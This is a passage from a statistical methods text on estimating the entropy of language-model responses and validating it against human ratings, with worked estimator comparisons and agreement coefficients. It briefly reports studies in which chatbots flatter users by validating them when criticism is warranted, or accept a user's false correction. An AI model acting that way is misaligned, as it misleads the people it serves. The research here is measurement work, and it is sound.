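With fixed labels, K is the number of labels that the model might produce. With free text, nobody knows K, so people usually substitute the number of groups in the sample. For the model with 50 answers, the sample contains about nine groups on average, and using that number raises the average estimate only to 2.59 nats. Using the true K would raise it to 4.63 nats, and neither estimate is close to the true entropy of 3.91 nats.

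*Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) distinguishes corrections of this kind, which suit a known or small number of categories, from those that allow for a large and unknown number. The Chao–Shen estimator is of the second kind. It comes from ecology, where researchers estimate species diversity from a sample that is bound to miss some species.

It relies on coverage, the total probability of the categories that appear in the sample:

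C = Σ p_k over the categories seen.

The remainder, 1 − C, is the chance that the next response will fall into a new category. The usual estimate, called Good–Turing, is

Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of categories with exactly one response. A sample with many of these singletons suggests that more categories are still to come.

Chao and Shen make two adjustments. Observed frequencies sum to 1, but, as *An improved estimator of Shannon entropy with applications to systems with memory* (2022) points out, the true probabilities of the categories seen sum to less than 1 whenever the sample has missed some. Multiplying each frequency by Ĉ allows for this. The estimator then divides each category's contribution by the chance that a sample of this size would include that category, so that a rare category in the sample also stands in for similar ones outside it. With q_k = Ĉ p̂_k,

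H_CS = −Σ q_k ln q_k / (1 − (1 − q_k)ⁿ).

McCabe and colleagues instead describe coverage as the share of all possible categories that the sample contains, which can differ greatly from the share of probability. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and nine other answers share the rest, a sample with only the common answer covers 90% of the probability but 10% of the categories. The Good–Turing formula estimates the share of probability, and *SENECA*, a follow-up by McCabe and Huang (2026), also defines coverage that way.

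The difference affects the hybrid estimator that McCabe and colleagues propose. For a sample with k groups, they use the Good–Turing formula to estimate the total number of categories as kn/(n − f₁). This equals k when there are no singletons and is undefined when every response is a singleton. They therefore add a second estimate, based on a network whose links are weighted by the average entailment probability between each pair of responses. This estimate is the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian. It behaves like a count of groups but can be fractional. The hybrid method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone if every response is a singleton. It then replaces Ĉ in the Chao–Shen formula with k divided by the chosen estimate.

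When the Good–Turing number is larger, this gives exactly the Chao–Shen result. When the network estimate is larger, this uses a share of categories in place of a share of probability. Unseen categories are usually rarer, on average, than seen ones, so the two shares differ and the substitution should tend to overcorrect.

Samples in which all the responses agree, or all differ, show how much a correction depends on its assumptions. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats, yet it gives ten identical responses in 35% of samples. Miller–Madow (with K set to the number of groups seen) and Chao–Shen both return 0 for such a sample, because it contains no trace of another answer. When all ten responses differ, Ĉ is 0 and the Chao–Shen formula is undefined. Arora and colleagues therefore set f₁ to n − 1, which gives 4.82 nats, the entropy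 of over 120 equally likely answers. Ten responses are too few to distinguish 120 possible answers from 1,000, so this estimate comes mostly from the choice of f₁.

### The basil answers again

The ten answers about storing basil formed groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1 when every detail had to match. Moving the answer that mentioned a bag into the main counter group changed the counts to 7, 2 and 1.

For the finer grouping, the plug-in entropy is 1.09 nats. Miller–Madow adds (4 − 1)/20 = 0.15. For Chao–Shen, two singletons in ten responses give Ĉ = 0.8, which shrinks the frequencies to 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. The chances that a sample of ten would include categories of these sizes are 0.999, 0.83, 0.57 and 0.57. Dividing each category's entropy term by its chance of inclusion gives between 0.35 and 0.36 nats per category, and the total is 1.42.

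| Estimator | Counts 6, 2, 1, 1 | Counts 7, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Miller–Madow | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| Chao–Shen | 1.42 | 1.00 |

Regrouping one response lowers the plug-in score by 0.29 nats, which is about twice the Miller–Madow correction and nearly as large as the Chao–Shen correction of 0.33. The choice of grouping therefore matters about as much as the choice of estimator, and correcting the score does not determine which grouping to use. Under Chao–Shen, the scores for the two groupings differ even more, by 0.42 nats, because merging the response also removes a singleton, which the method uses as evidence of unseen answers.

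An overly strict grouping rule can reverse the usual bias. The plug-in estimator tends to be too low, but McCabe and colleagues note that the final score may be too high if the software separates paraphrases. In that case, correcting for unseen categories makes the result worse.

### How large the errors are

McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators on five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They used three existing question-answering datasets and a new one, POTATO, which has 131 generated questions, each with several right answers. They sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, calculated each score from ten responses, and compared it with a reference, the probability-weighted entropy of 100 responses. The table below gives the square roots of their reported mean squared errors for four of the twenty combinations of model and dataset, in nats, assuming natural logarithms.

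| Questions and model | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge), Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| POTATO, Phi-3.5 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), Mistral-7B | 1.43 | 1.14 | 0.85 |

The hybrid estimator had the smallest error in all twenty combinations, despite the theoretical objection to its version of coverage. But an error of 0.85 nats is larger than the entire range of scores for a yes/no question.

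The reference is itself an estimate from 100 responses, so it can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and it is biased downward because it ignores unseen categories. For example, one POTATO question asks for a piece by Beethoven, who wrote several hundred, so 100 responses can't cover them all. McCabe and colleagues found that each further batch of ten responses added little information well before the hundredth response. This suggests that the estimate was changing slowly by then, but it doesn't show that the estimate was close to the true entropy. For prompts with many rare answers, the real errors of the plug-in estimator are probably larger than those in the table.

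Corrected estimates can also be too high. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B happened to give a very rare second answer among its first ten responses. The reference entropy was below 0.05 nats in each case, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times as large.

McCabe and Huang simulated distributions whose entropy they knew, so they did not need a reference. They drew 1,000 samples of ten from each of 72 distributions, which had between 2 and 50 categories. Their own estimator, SENECA, starts with an estimate of the total probability of the categories missing from the sample. It shrinks the observed frequencies to make room for this probability, which it spreads over an estimated number of unseen categories. It then calculates how much probability a sample of ten from the resulting distribution would be expected to miss, and adjusts the starting estimate until the two amounts match.

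With ten or fewer equally likely categories, the root-mean-squared error was 0.33 nats for the plug-in estimator, 0.26 for Chao–Shen and 0.25 for SENECA. With 20 to 50 categories, the errors were 1.39, 0.73 and 0.49. None of the eight estimators in the comparison had an average error much below 0.25 nats on any family of distributions, so a better estimator can only partly make up for a small sample.

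The best formula also depends on the number of categories, which is usually unknown. In simulations with ten samples, Arora and colleagues found that Miller–Madow had the smallest errors for five categories, the jackknife for ten, and Chao–Shen for 100 or more. The jackknife estimates the bias by recalculating the score with each response left out in turn.

These differences matter much less if the score is only used to rank prompts. When McCabe and Huang used entropy to detect wrong answers, the AUROCs of five corrected estimators, including Chao–Shen and SENECA, differed by no more than about 0.00055. All five did better than the uncorrected scores.

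### What one score leaves out

Ten responses can form 42 different sets of group sizes, but these produce only 39 different plug-in scores, because three pairs of sets give the same score. For example, counts of 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and counts of 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 both give 1.75 nats, although the model has one favourite answer in the first case and four equally common answers in the second.

In the basil example, too, different counts can produce the same entropy. Counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give exactly the same entropy as counts of 4, 3 and 3. With the first set, most users would get the same advice, while with the second they would get one of three competing recommendations in nearly equal proportions. A rater who saw both sets of responses could reasonably call the second less consistent, but the entropy score would not reflect that difference.

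The Chao–Shen estimator does separate the two sets, but it gives the 4–3–3 set the lower entropy, 1.11 nats against 1.42, because that set has no singletons. The estimator adjusts for unseen categories, which the rater may not have had in mind. Publishing the counts next to the score lets readers see the difference. If space is short, the number of groups and the share of the largest group convey most of it.

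### Dividing by the maximum

Some studies divide entropy by its largest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1. The score depends on which maximum they use.

Dividing the entropy by ln n, where n is the number of responses, makes the score depend on sample size. A model that splits evenly between "yes" and "no" scores 0.69/2.30 = 0.30 with ten responses and 0.69/4.61 = 0.15 with 100, so the larger sample makes the same behaviour look twice as consistent.

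Dividing entropy by ln K gives a score that depends on what K counts. If K is the number of groups in the sample, a 5–5 split and ten different answers both score 1. The basil counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 score 0.79, below the 5–5 split, although their entropy in nats is higher. If K is the number of labels on the researcher's list, adding an "other" label that the model never uses lowers the score of the 5–5 split from 1 to 0.63.

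Normalising changes only the units when every prompt has the same labels and the same number of responses, as in the four-option multiple-choice tests of Wei and colleagues. Reporting the entropy in nats, together with n, K and the estimator, is safer for comparisons between studies.

### How many responses to draw

Ten responses per prompt is a reasonable start for ranking prompts by how much their responses vary. Abdaljalil and colleagues found little improvement beyond ten when they used their score to detect errors. But with ten responses, many prompts tie at 0, the bottom of the ranking. A prompt that produces a different answer 5% of the time has a 60% chance of giving ten identical responses, which makes it look the same as a prompt whose answer never changes. If rare answers matter, about 3/q responses give a 95% chance of seeing at least one answer that occurs with probability q,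 which is about 60 responses for a probability of 5% and about 300 for 1%.

Estimating the level of entropy for a single prompt takes more. Besides the bias, the score varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of roughly

√[(Σ p_k (ln p_k)² − H²) / n].

For true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of the entropy estimate is approximately 0.23 nats with ten responses and 0.07 with 100. The bias falls from about 0.15 nats to about 0.015. The standard deviation formula is only a rough guide for small samples, and it wrongly gives zero when all categories are equally likely. Grouping the extra responses can take a lot of computation, because 100 responses that all differ in meaning need 9,900 entailment judgements.

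Research on people suggests similar sample sizes for open-ended prompts. Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, used existing datasets in which people supplied the last word of a sentence. They analysed 476 German and 3,085 English sentences, each with at least 100 responses. For each sentence, they shuffled the responses 1,000 times and tracked the average entropy as they added responses one at a time. They called the average stable once it changed by less than 0.005 bits (0.0035 nats) per added response.

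By this standard, 90% of the sentences were stable after 111 responses in German and 81 in English. Sentences with an entropy below 1 bit (0.69 nats) needed about 20 responses on average. Those above 2.5 bits (1.73 nats) needed 87 in German and 67 in English.

However, an estimate that changes slowly can still be well below the true value. Under the leading formula for the bias, a sentence with 50 possible endings would meet the stability criterion at about 84 responses, when its entropy was still about 0.29 nats too low. The numbers for people also can't simply be applied to models. For "The elite country club was luxurious and __", people's answers had an entropy of 2.97 nats, but GPT-4o wrote "exclusive" in 96% of samples, giving an entropy of 0.21 nats. A practical approach is to keep sampling the prompts whose entropy has not settled, as Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues recommend for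 studies of people.

Detecting a change in one prompt's entropy is harder than measuring its level because both measurements contain noise. With the same four probabilities and ten responses each time, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 0.33 nats, so only a difference of about 0.65 nats or more would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Detecting a change of 0.3 nats with 80% probability takes roughly 100 responses before the change and 100 after. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise and allows fewer responses per prompt, but the choice of prompts also adds uncertainty.

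Averaging does not remove bias, so comparing scores from samples of different sizes is a problem. With four categories, increasing the sample from 10 responses to 100 raises the average plug-in score by about 0.14 nats even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the same number of responses each time. If one sample is already larger, they can repeatedly pick a random subset of the smaller size and average the scores.

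The same problem affects the calculation that subtracts the average entropy within each wording of a prompt from the pooled entropy. The pooled sample is always larger, so its bias is smaller, and the difference comes out too high. If a model answers "yes" half the time under both of two wordings, the true effect of wording is zero, but with five responses to each, the calculated effect would be about 0.06 nats on average.

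This bias can change published findings. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of nouns is related to the adjectives people use with them. The study's measure also depends on subtracting one entropy from another. In Italian, the strength of the relationship fell from 20.0% of its possible maximum with the plug-in estimator to 11.4% with a Bayesian one. The relationship remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages they tested, but in most of them it was little more than half as strong.

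## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement with them

Researchers check an entropy score against human ratings, or a summary of them such as an average. The result depends on the exact question that raters answer. Raters can give opposite answers about the same ten responses when asked "Do these responses agree with each other?" and "Are these responses right?", so an entropy score that matches one set of answers may not match the other.

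### Four questions for raters

| Question | What raters read | What their answers check | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these two responses mean the same? | A prompt and two responses | The grouping | Kappa or alpha for same/different, Spearman for graded similarity |
| How varied is this set? | A prompt and all its responses | The entropy score | Spearman |
| Is this answer correct? | A prompt and one answer | Use of the score to find errors | AUROC |
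| Does this response show the trait? | A prompt, one response and a definition | Use of the score as a sign of that trait | AUROC for the score, kappa, alpha or AC1 for the raters |

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, asked people to compare the meaning of two responses on a scale from 0 to 5, with a description and an example for each number. A 3 means that the texts are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. A 4 means that only unimportant details differ. A careful rater could give either number to the basil answer that adds a bag over the leaves, depending on whether the bag seems important. Instructions written for a particular study can settle such cases in advance. Ratings of pairs can show that the software separates paraphrases or merges contradictions. But even when the grouping is good, the score may be poor because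 the entropy is estimated badly.

Asking raters how varied a whole set of responses is tests the score more directly. The instructions have to define variety, because otherwise some raters will count differences in phrasing and others only differences in advice. Raters can sort the ten responses into piles, each containing responses with the same meaning. The pile sizes give an entropy in nats, so researchers can compare the values of the two scores as well as their rankings. Rating each set on a scale from "all the same" to "all different" takes less work, but then researchers can only compare rankings.

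Raters can mark answers as correct only if the questions have definite answers. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied models that accept a user's false correction, and two of them audited the 690 test items in their main experiments. After they resolved their disagreements, only 462 items passed, and later checks left 457. They then reran part of the study on 300 questions from this smaller pool. Without such an audit, some of the "errors" that entropy seems to miss may be faults in the questions. Researchers also have to decide which response the raters mark, because entropy is calculated from all ten.

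The question about a trait matters when someone uses entropy to measure something else, such as incoherence or a tendency to flatter users. Raters then judge the trait from a written definition and don't need to think about variation. Asking about many traits at once makes agreement look better than it is. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), annotators chose from 31 types of bias for each sentence of a news article. For one sentence, two annotators chose no types in common but still counted as agreeing on 26 of the 31, because neither had chosen those 26. Adding more irrelevant types would have raised their agreement further.

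### Choosing the prompts

If researchers choose prompts at random from those the score will be used on, the results will apply to those prompts. But many of the prompts may have an entropy of 0. If 70% do, a random sample of 100 will contain only about 30 prompts whose responses vary. Researchers can instead divide the prompts into bands by entropy and draw some from each band.

It is tempting to pick only the highest and lowest scores, because the contrast is clear and raters find the task easy. But this inflates the correlation. Suppose that ratings rise with entropy in a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere, and that their correlation over all prompts is r. If the standard deviation of entropy among the selected prompts is u times its value among all prompts, the correlation in the selected sample is

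r′ = r u / √(1 − r² + r² u²).

If entropy is normally distributed, keeping only the prompts in the top and bottom tenths gives u = 1.80, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.72. Keeping only the middle half gives u = 0.38, and the same correlation appears as 0.21. Both changes come from the choice of prompts, not from the quality of the raters or the score. Selecting extremes also inflates the AUROC, because it removes the prompts that are hardest to rank.

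A researcher who draws prompts from every entropy band, including the middle ones, can weight the results to restore the bands' original proportions. For example, suppose 700 prompts have zero entropy and 300 do not, and the researcher draws 50 from each group. Each rated prompt then represents 14 prompts in the first group and 6 in the second, and those numbers are the weights. This only works if the researcher draws at random within each band and records how many prompts the band contains and how many they drew.

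Mixing different kinds of prompts can also create a correlation. Wu and colleagues took half of their 100 prompts from reading-comprehension questions and half from real conversations with chatbots. On the six-point scale, participants rated pairs of responses to the reading questions about one point more similar, on average, than pairs of responses to the conversation prompts. A score that only distinguished the two kinds of prompt would therefore correlate with the ratings across the whole set. Wu and colleagues also reported results for each kind separately, which shows whether the score correlates with the ratings within each kind.

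### The 45 pairs from ten responses

Ten responses form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so 100 prompts give 4,500 pairs, and rating each pair five times would require 22,500 ratings. Wu and colleagues left out pairs of identical responses, which reduced the number of pairs to 2,938. They collected 14,880 ratings from 2,976 people, each of whom rated five pairs from five different prompts. At $1 per person, the ratings cost just under $3,000 before any fees.

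Before excluding pairs of identical texts, they had tested them separately with 20 people. Seventeen gave the expected 5, but the other three gave 4, 3 and 0. The person who gave 0 presumably made a slip or wasn't reading, which gives an idea of the noise in ratings collected this way.

Pairs from the same prompt are not independent evidence. In the basil example, 16 of the 45 pairs have both responses in the same group under the strict grouping of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Moving the answer with the bag into the largest group raises this to 22, so one decision about one response changes six pairs. A study of 20 prompts has 900 pairs, but the number of prompts limits what it can establish.

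Wu and colleagues averaged the pair ratings for each prompt and used the result as their human score for how consistent the responses were. This average measures something different from entropy. If raters judged every pair perfectly, the share of pairs that differ would be 29/45 = 0.64 for ten responses in groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and 33/45 = 0.73 for groups of 4, 3 and 3. Both sets have an entropy of 1.09 nats, but their pair averages differ because averaging over pairs gives more weight to large groups. Entropy therefore can't correlate perfectly with an average over pairs, even if raters make no mistakes. Asking raters to sort responses into piles avoids this mismatch.

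### Blinding, instructions and a pilot

Raters shouldn't know the entropy score, which model wrote the responses or what result the researchers hope for. A rater who knows that a set scored high may look harder for differences. The prompts and the responses within each set should also be shuffled, because raters could infer the scores if the prompts appeared in order of entropy. The person who checks the questions should work blind too. Dutta and colleagues audited their test items without access to the models' results, so they couldn't reject an item because a model had done badly on it.

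Written instructions should describe each category and give examples that belong in it and examples that don't. According to Menzner and Leidner, good instructions usually take several rounds of trial ratings, with revisions after each. Disagreements in these trials help researchers find gaps in the instructions, such as no rule on whether a year and a full date count as the same answer. The trial prompts should stay out of the validation set, because the researchers have fitted the instructions to them.

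In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) trained 328 participants to rate how likely one event was to follow from another, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant received feedback on five practice examples, then rated up to 30 items with five attention checks mixed in. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who failed more than one check, which left 25 to 30 ratings for each of the 210 items. They then had new participants rate 30 of the items. The average ratings from the two groups had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, and a third group, which saw slightly different wording, reached 0.97.

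Few studies can afford so many ratings per item. A fixed budget means choosing between more raters per prompt, which makes each prompt's average more reliable, and more prompts, which gives a better estimate of how the score performs in general. Three to five raters per prompt is a common compromise, but the number should take the pilot results into account, since vague questions need more raters than clear ones.

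### A blinded check of sycophancy labels

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) provides a useful template for a small check. The study measured how often four chatbots gave responses meant to preserve a user's self-image when criticism was warranted. The prompts were Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum's community had judged each of these posters to be at fault. GPT-4o labelled every response for three traits: validating the user, softening criticism ("indirectness") and accepting the user's description of the situation ("framing").

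To check these labels, Klem and Peters set aside 500 responses covering all four chatbots and every way of accessing them. They then drew a stratified sample from these responses that spanned the range of GPT-4o's scores. Two people independently labelled 100 responses for each trait. The raters saw the post, the response and the written criteria GPT-4o had received, but not which chatbot had written the response or how the researchers had accessed it.

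| Trait | Raw agreement, two people | Kappa, two people | Kappa, each person with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.26 and 0.27 |
| Indirectness | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 and 0.22 |
| Framing | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.30 and 0.19 |

The two people agreed with each other more than either agreed with GPT-4o, most clearly on framing. They marked framing in 31 and 36 of the 100 responses, and GPT-4o marked it in 53. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the raters' label frequencies alone would produce. Given the difference in rates, the first person's kappa with GPT-4o would have been only 0.57 even if GPT-4o had marked every response that person marked. The actual value was 0.30, so they also disagreed about which responses showed framing.

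This study checked an automatic judge and did not calculate entropy, but a study of entropy could use a similar design. It could draw prompts from each band of entropy scores, hide the scores from the raters and have two or more people rate every set of responses. Klem and Peters sent each prompt three times through the chatbots' consumer interfaces, and GPT-4o gave all three responses the same label in 75.8% of cases. Some of the variation in the other cases may come from GPT-4o's labelling errors rather than from the chatbots, so entropy computed from automatic labels may partly reflect the judge's errors.

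### Keeping disagreement

Researchers often resolve disagreements by discussion or drop the items on which raters differ. Both practices make the reference look more certain than it was. In the sycophancy check, the two people agreed on 79 of the 100 responses for validation, 74 for indirectness and 83 for framing. On the 79 validation responses, GPT-4o's kappa with their shared judgement was 0.35, higher than its kappa with either person on all 100. At least part of the increase comes from leaving out the responses that people found hard to judge.

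Disagreement can also be informative. Kamath and colleagues found that ratings clustered tightly for events that most people considered very likely or very unlikely, and spread out for those in between. No item had raters who agreed closely on a medium likelihood, so an average of 50 meant that people disagreed, which the average alone would not show. People also took longer to rate items with more disagreement (with a weak Spearman correlation of 0.31), which Kamath and colleagues take as a sign that the disagreement came from difficulty rather than noise.

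Discussion makes sense when the question has a factual answer that one rater may have missed. Dutta and colleagues used it when two of them labelled 160 conversations to check their automatic grader. Judgements of variety or tone may have no factual answer, so it is better to keep the individual ratings. In either case, researchers should calculate agreement from the ratings people gave before the discussion.

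### Spearman correlation for graded ratings

Entropy is in nats and human ratings are usually points on a scale, so the two can't be equal. Spearman's correlation avoids the problem by comparing ranks. Researchers rank the prompts once by entropy and once by average rating, then calculate the ordinary correlation between the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a prompt's two ranks and n is the number of prompts. Suppose that five prompts have entropy ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and human ranks of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

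Wu and colleagues chose Spearman's correlation because their ratings came from a six-point scale and they did not want to assume a straight-line relationship. Spearman's correlation does not measure the level of the score, so doubling every entropy value would leave ρ unchanged. If raters scored consistency rather than variation, a good entropy score should correlate negatively with their ratings.

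For the same reason, Spearman's correlation is a poor measure of agreement between two people who use the same scale. If one rater always gives one point more than the other, their correlation is 1, although they never give the same rating.

### AUROC for a yes/no reference

When the human judgement is yes/no, such as right or wrong, the AUROC measures how well entropy separates the two groups. For right/wrong judgements, it is the share of all pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher entropy, with ties counting as half. For example, if three answers marked wrong have entropies of 0.80, 0.61 and 0.33 nats, and four marked right have 0.69, 0.33, 0 and 0, then the wrong answer at 0.80 is higher than all four right ones, the one at 0.61 is higher than three, and the one at 0.33 is higher than two and ties with one. The AUROC is (4 + 3 + 2.5)/12 = 0.79.

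AUROC doesn't require a threshold, and its expected value doesn't depend on the number of wrong answers as long as they are the same kind of wrong answer. Ties at an entropy of 0, which are common with only ten responses, pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

### What cutting entropy into high and low loses

Some studies label each prompt "high" or "low" entropy and compare these labels with raters' labels. This discards how far apart prompts are in entropy. With a threshold of 0.4 nats, a yes/no question whose ten responses split 9–1 (0.33 nats) is labeled low and one with an 8–2 split (0.50 nats) is labeled high, though they differ by one response. A prompt whose responses split evenly into five categories (1.61 nats) gets the same label as the 8–2 split.

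If entropy and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, splitting entropy into high and low at its median lowers the correlation to 0.40. This reduces precision about as much as discarding a third of the prompts. Splitting the ratings at their median as well lowers the correlation to 0.33, which is also the value of kappa in that case. When only entropy is split, a split further from the median lowers the correlation more. For example, labelling only the top tenth of entropy values as high lowers it to 0.29.

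Researchers can also adjust the threshold after seeing the ratings. If they try ten thresholds and report only the best result, the reported agreement will be too high. A threshold makes sense when the score will trigger a yes/no decision, such as whether a person reviews an answer. Researchers should then fix the threshold before they compare the scores with the ratings, and also report the Spearman correlation or AUROC for the scores without a threshold.

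### Kappa, alpha and AC1 for labels

Raters who label items at random will still agree on some of them. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract an estimate of that agreement and rescale the result:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than the chance estimate.

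For Cohen's kappa with two labels, *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the chance estimate as

p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items that each rater labels positive. In the sycophancy check, the two people marked 26% and 30% of responses as indirect. Chance agreement is 0.26 × 0.30 + 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.596, the observed agreement is 0.74, and kappa is 0.144/0.404 = 0.36.

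Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits online panels in which different people rate different items. Researchers can also choose how much each disagreement counts. With squared differences on a scale from 0 to 5, the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 counts as 1, and the disagreement between a 0 and a 5 counts as 25.

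Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance estimate. For two labels it is

p_e = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the average share of positive labels. The reasoning is that raters agree by luck only on items where they guess. AC1 estimates the share of guesses as 4p(1 − p), which shrinks as one label becomes dominant, and assumes that half of the guesses produce agreement.

These choices matter most when one label is rare. Suppose that two raters label 100 sets of responses as "low" or "high" in variation.

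| | Rater B: low | Rater B: high |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: high | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 sets, so the raw agreement is 0.92. Each rater labels 6% of the sets high. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, which leaves little room for improvement, and

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, and

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

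Alpha is also 0.29. PABAK, which always sets chance agreement at 0.5, is 0.84. If the same eight disagreements occurred among 46 low–low and 46 high–high sets, kappa, AC1 and PABAK would all be 0.84. The coefficients differ here because one label is much more common than the other, which is known as the prevalence effect.

The counts are easier to interpret. Rater B agrees with 90 of rater A's 94 low labels (96%) but only 2 of the 6 high labels (33%). AC1 mostly reflects the agreement on low sets, while kappa is much more sensitive to the disagreement on high ones.

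### The dispute over which coefficient to report

Supporters of AC1 point to cases where kappa seems absurdly low. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* describes four pairs of clinicians who agreed on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.57, 0.60, 0.74 and 1, and their AC1 values were 0.76, 0.84, 0.82 and 1. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can approach 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gives a more extreme example from ratings of extracted legal issues. On one dimension, the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11.

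Kappa is also unstable when positive labels are rare. In the table of 100 sets, kappa would be 0.54 if both raters had rated two of the eight disputed sets high and the other six were still split evenly. It would be −0.05 if the raters had instead disagreed on the two sets they both rated high. AC1 stays between 0.89 and 0.93 throughout. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

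But stability is not much of an advantage if the coefficient stays high when raters can't tell the items apart. Suppose each rater labels a random 6% of sets high. They will agree on 88.7% of sets, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.87. An AC1 of 0.91 is therefore only slightly better than random labelling at the same rates. Menzner and Leidner make the same general point about both AC1 and PABAK.

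The problem is clearest when the ratings do not vary at all. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked two people to rate the quality of synthetic records of app users' behaviour, and reported AC1 because nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale. On one dimension, both people gave every record they rated a 5, so AC1 was 1. This confirms that they considered the records good, but the sample could not show whether they would have recognised a bad one. Kappa is undefined in such a case, as *ragR* (2026) notes, because its formula divides by zero.

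AC1 also depends on prevalence. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes it as largely unaffected, and finds that kappa begins to look too low once the more common label covers more than about 60% of items. For example, two raters might each recognise 80% of truly varied sets and 95% of uniform ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the sets are truly varied, kappa is 0.58 and AC1 is 0.59. If only 5% are, kappa falls to 0.33 and AC1 rises to 0.87, even though the raters are equally skilled in both cases.

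Verbal labels add to the confusion. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect", so agreement on the same 100 sets could be called either, depending on the statistic. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the scale doesn't apply to AC1.

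Many studies report several measures of agreement. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85 for the same yes/no answers, of which 11.8% were "yes". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to alpha and kappa because some safety labels are often much more common than others. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

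People usually use entropy scores to find the few prompts with varied or wrong responses, so the rare label matters most. This is a reason to prefer kappa or alpha to AC1 as the main coefficient, and to report how often raters agree on the rare label. The table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from it.

### Agreement among raters and agreement with the score

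A study needs to measure both how well raters agree with each other and how well the entropy score agrees with the raters. The first shows whether people can apply the instructions consistently, and the second shows whether the score tracks what they report. A good value for one doesn't guarantee a good value for the other. For example, raters might agree perfectly about which sets are varied while entropy ranks the sets differently. Raters might also agree because they share a mistake, such as treating longer responses as more varied.

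The usual approach is to calculate alpha or kappa among the human raters, then the Spearman correlation or AUROC between the entropy score and their combined judgement. Adding the score to the panel as an extra rater and calculating alpha for the whole group doesn't make sense, because the score is in different units and a panel of five people who agree with each other would hide the score's disagreement with them.

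Combined judgements are more reliable than individual ones because random errors partly cancel out. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one annotator's grade on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.57, below the level that Krippendorff considers reliable. The estimated reliability of the panels' average grades was 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula describes this gain. If a single rater has reliability ρ₁, the average of k raters has

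ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁).

If single ratings have a reliability of 0.57, the average of three raters' ratings has a reliability of 0.80. These two figures are easy to confuse, and averages can be useful even when alpha for single ratings is low.

### The reliability ceiling

Errors in the human reference limit how well any score can correlate with it. Let X be the panel's average rating for a prompt, and let T be the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. Then X = T + E, where E is the panel's random error, and the reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from T:

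reliability = Var(T) / Var(X).

If E is unrelated to the entropy score M, it adds to the variance of X without adding to its covariance with M. It follows that

corr(M, X) = corr(M, T) × √reliability.

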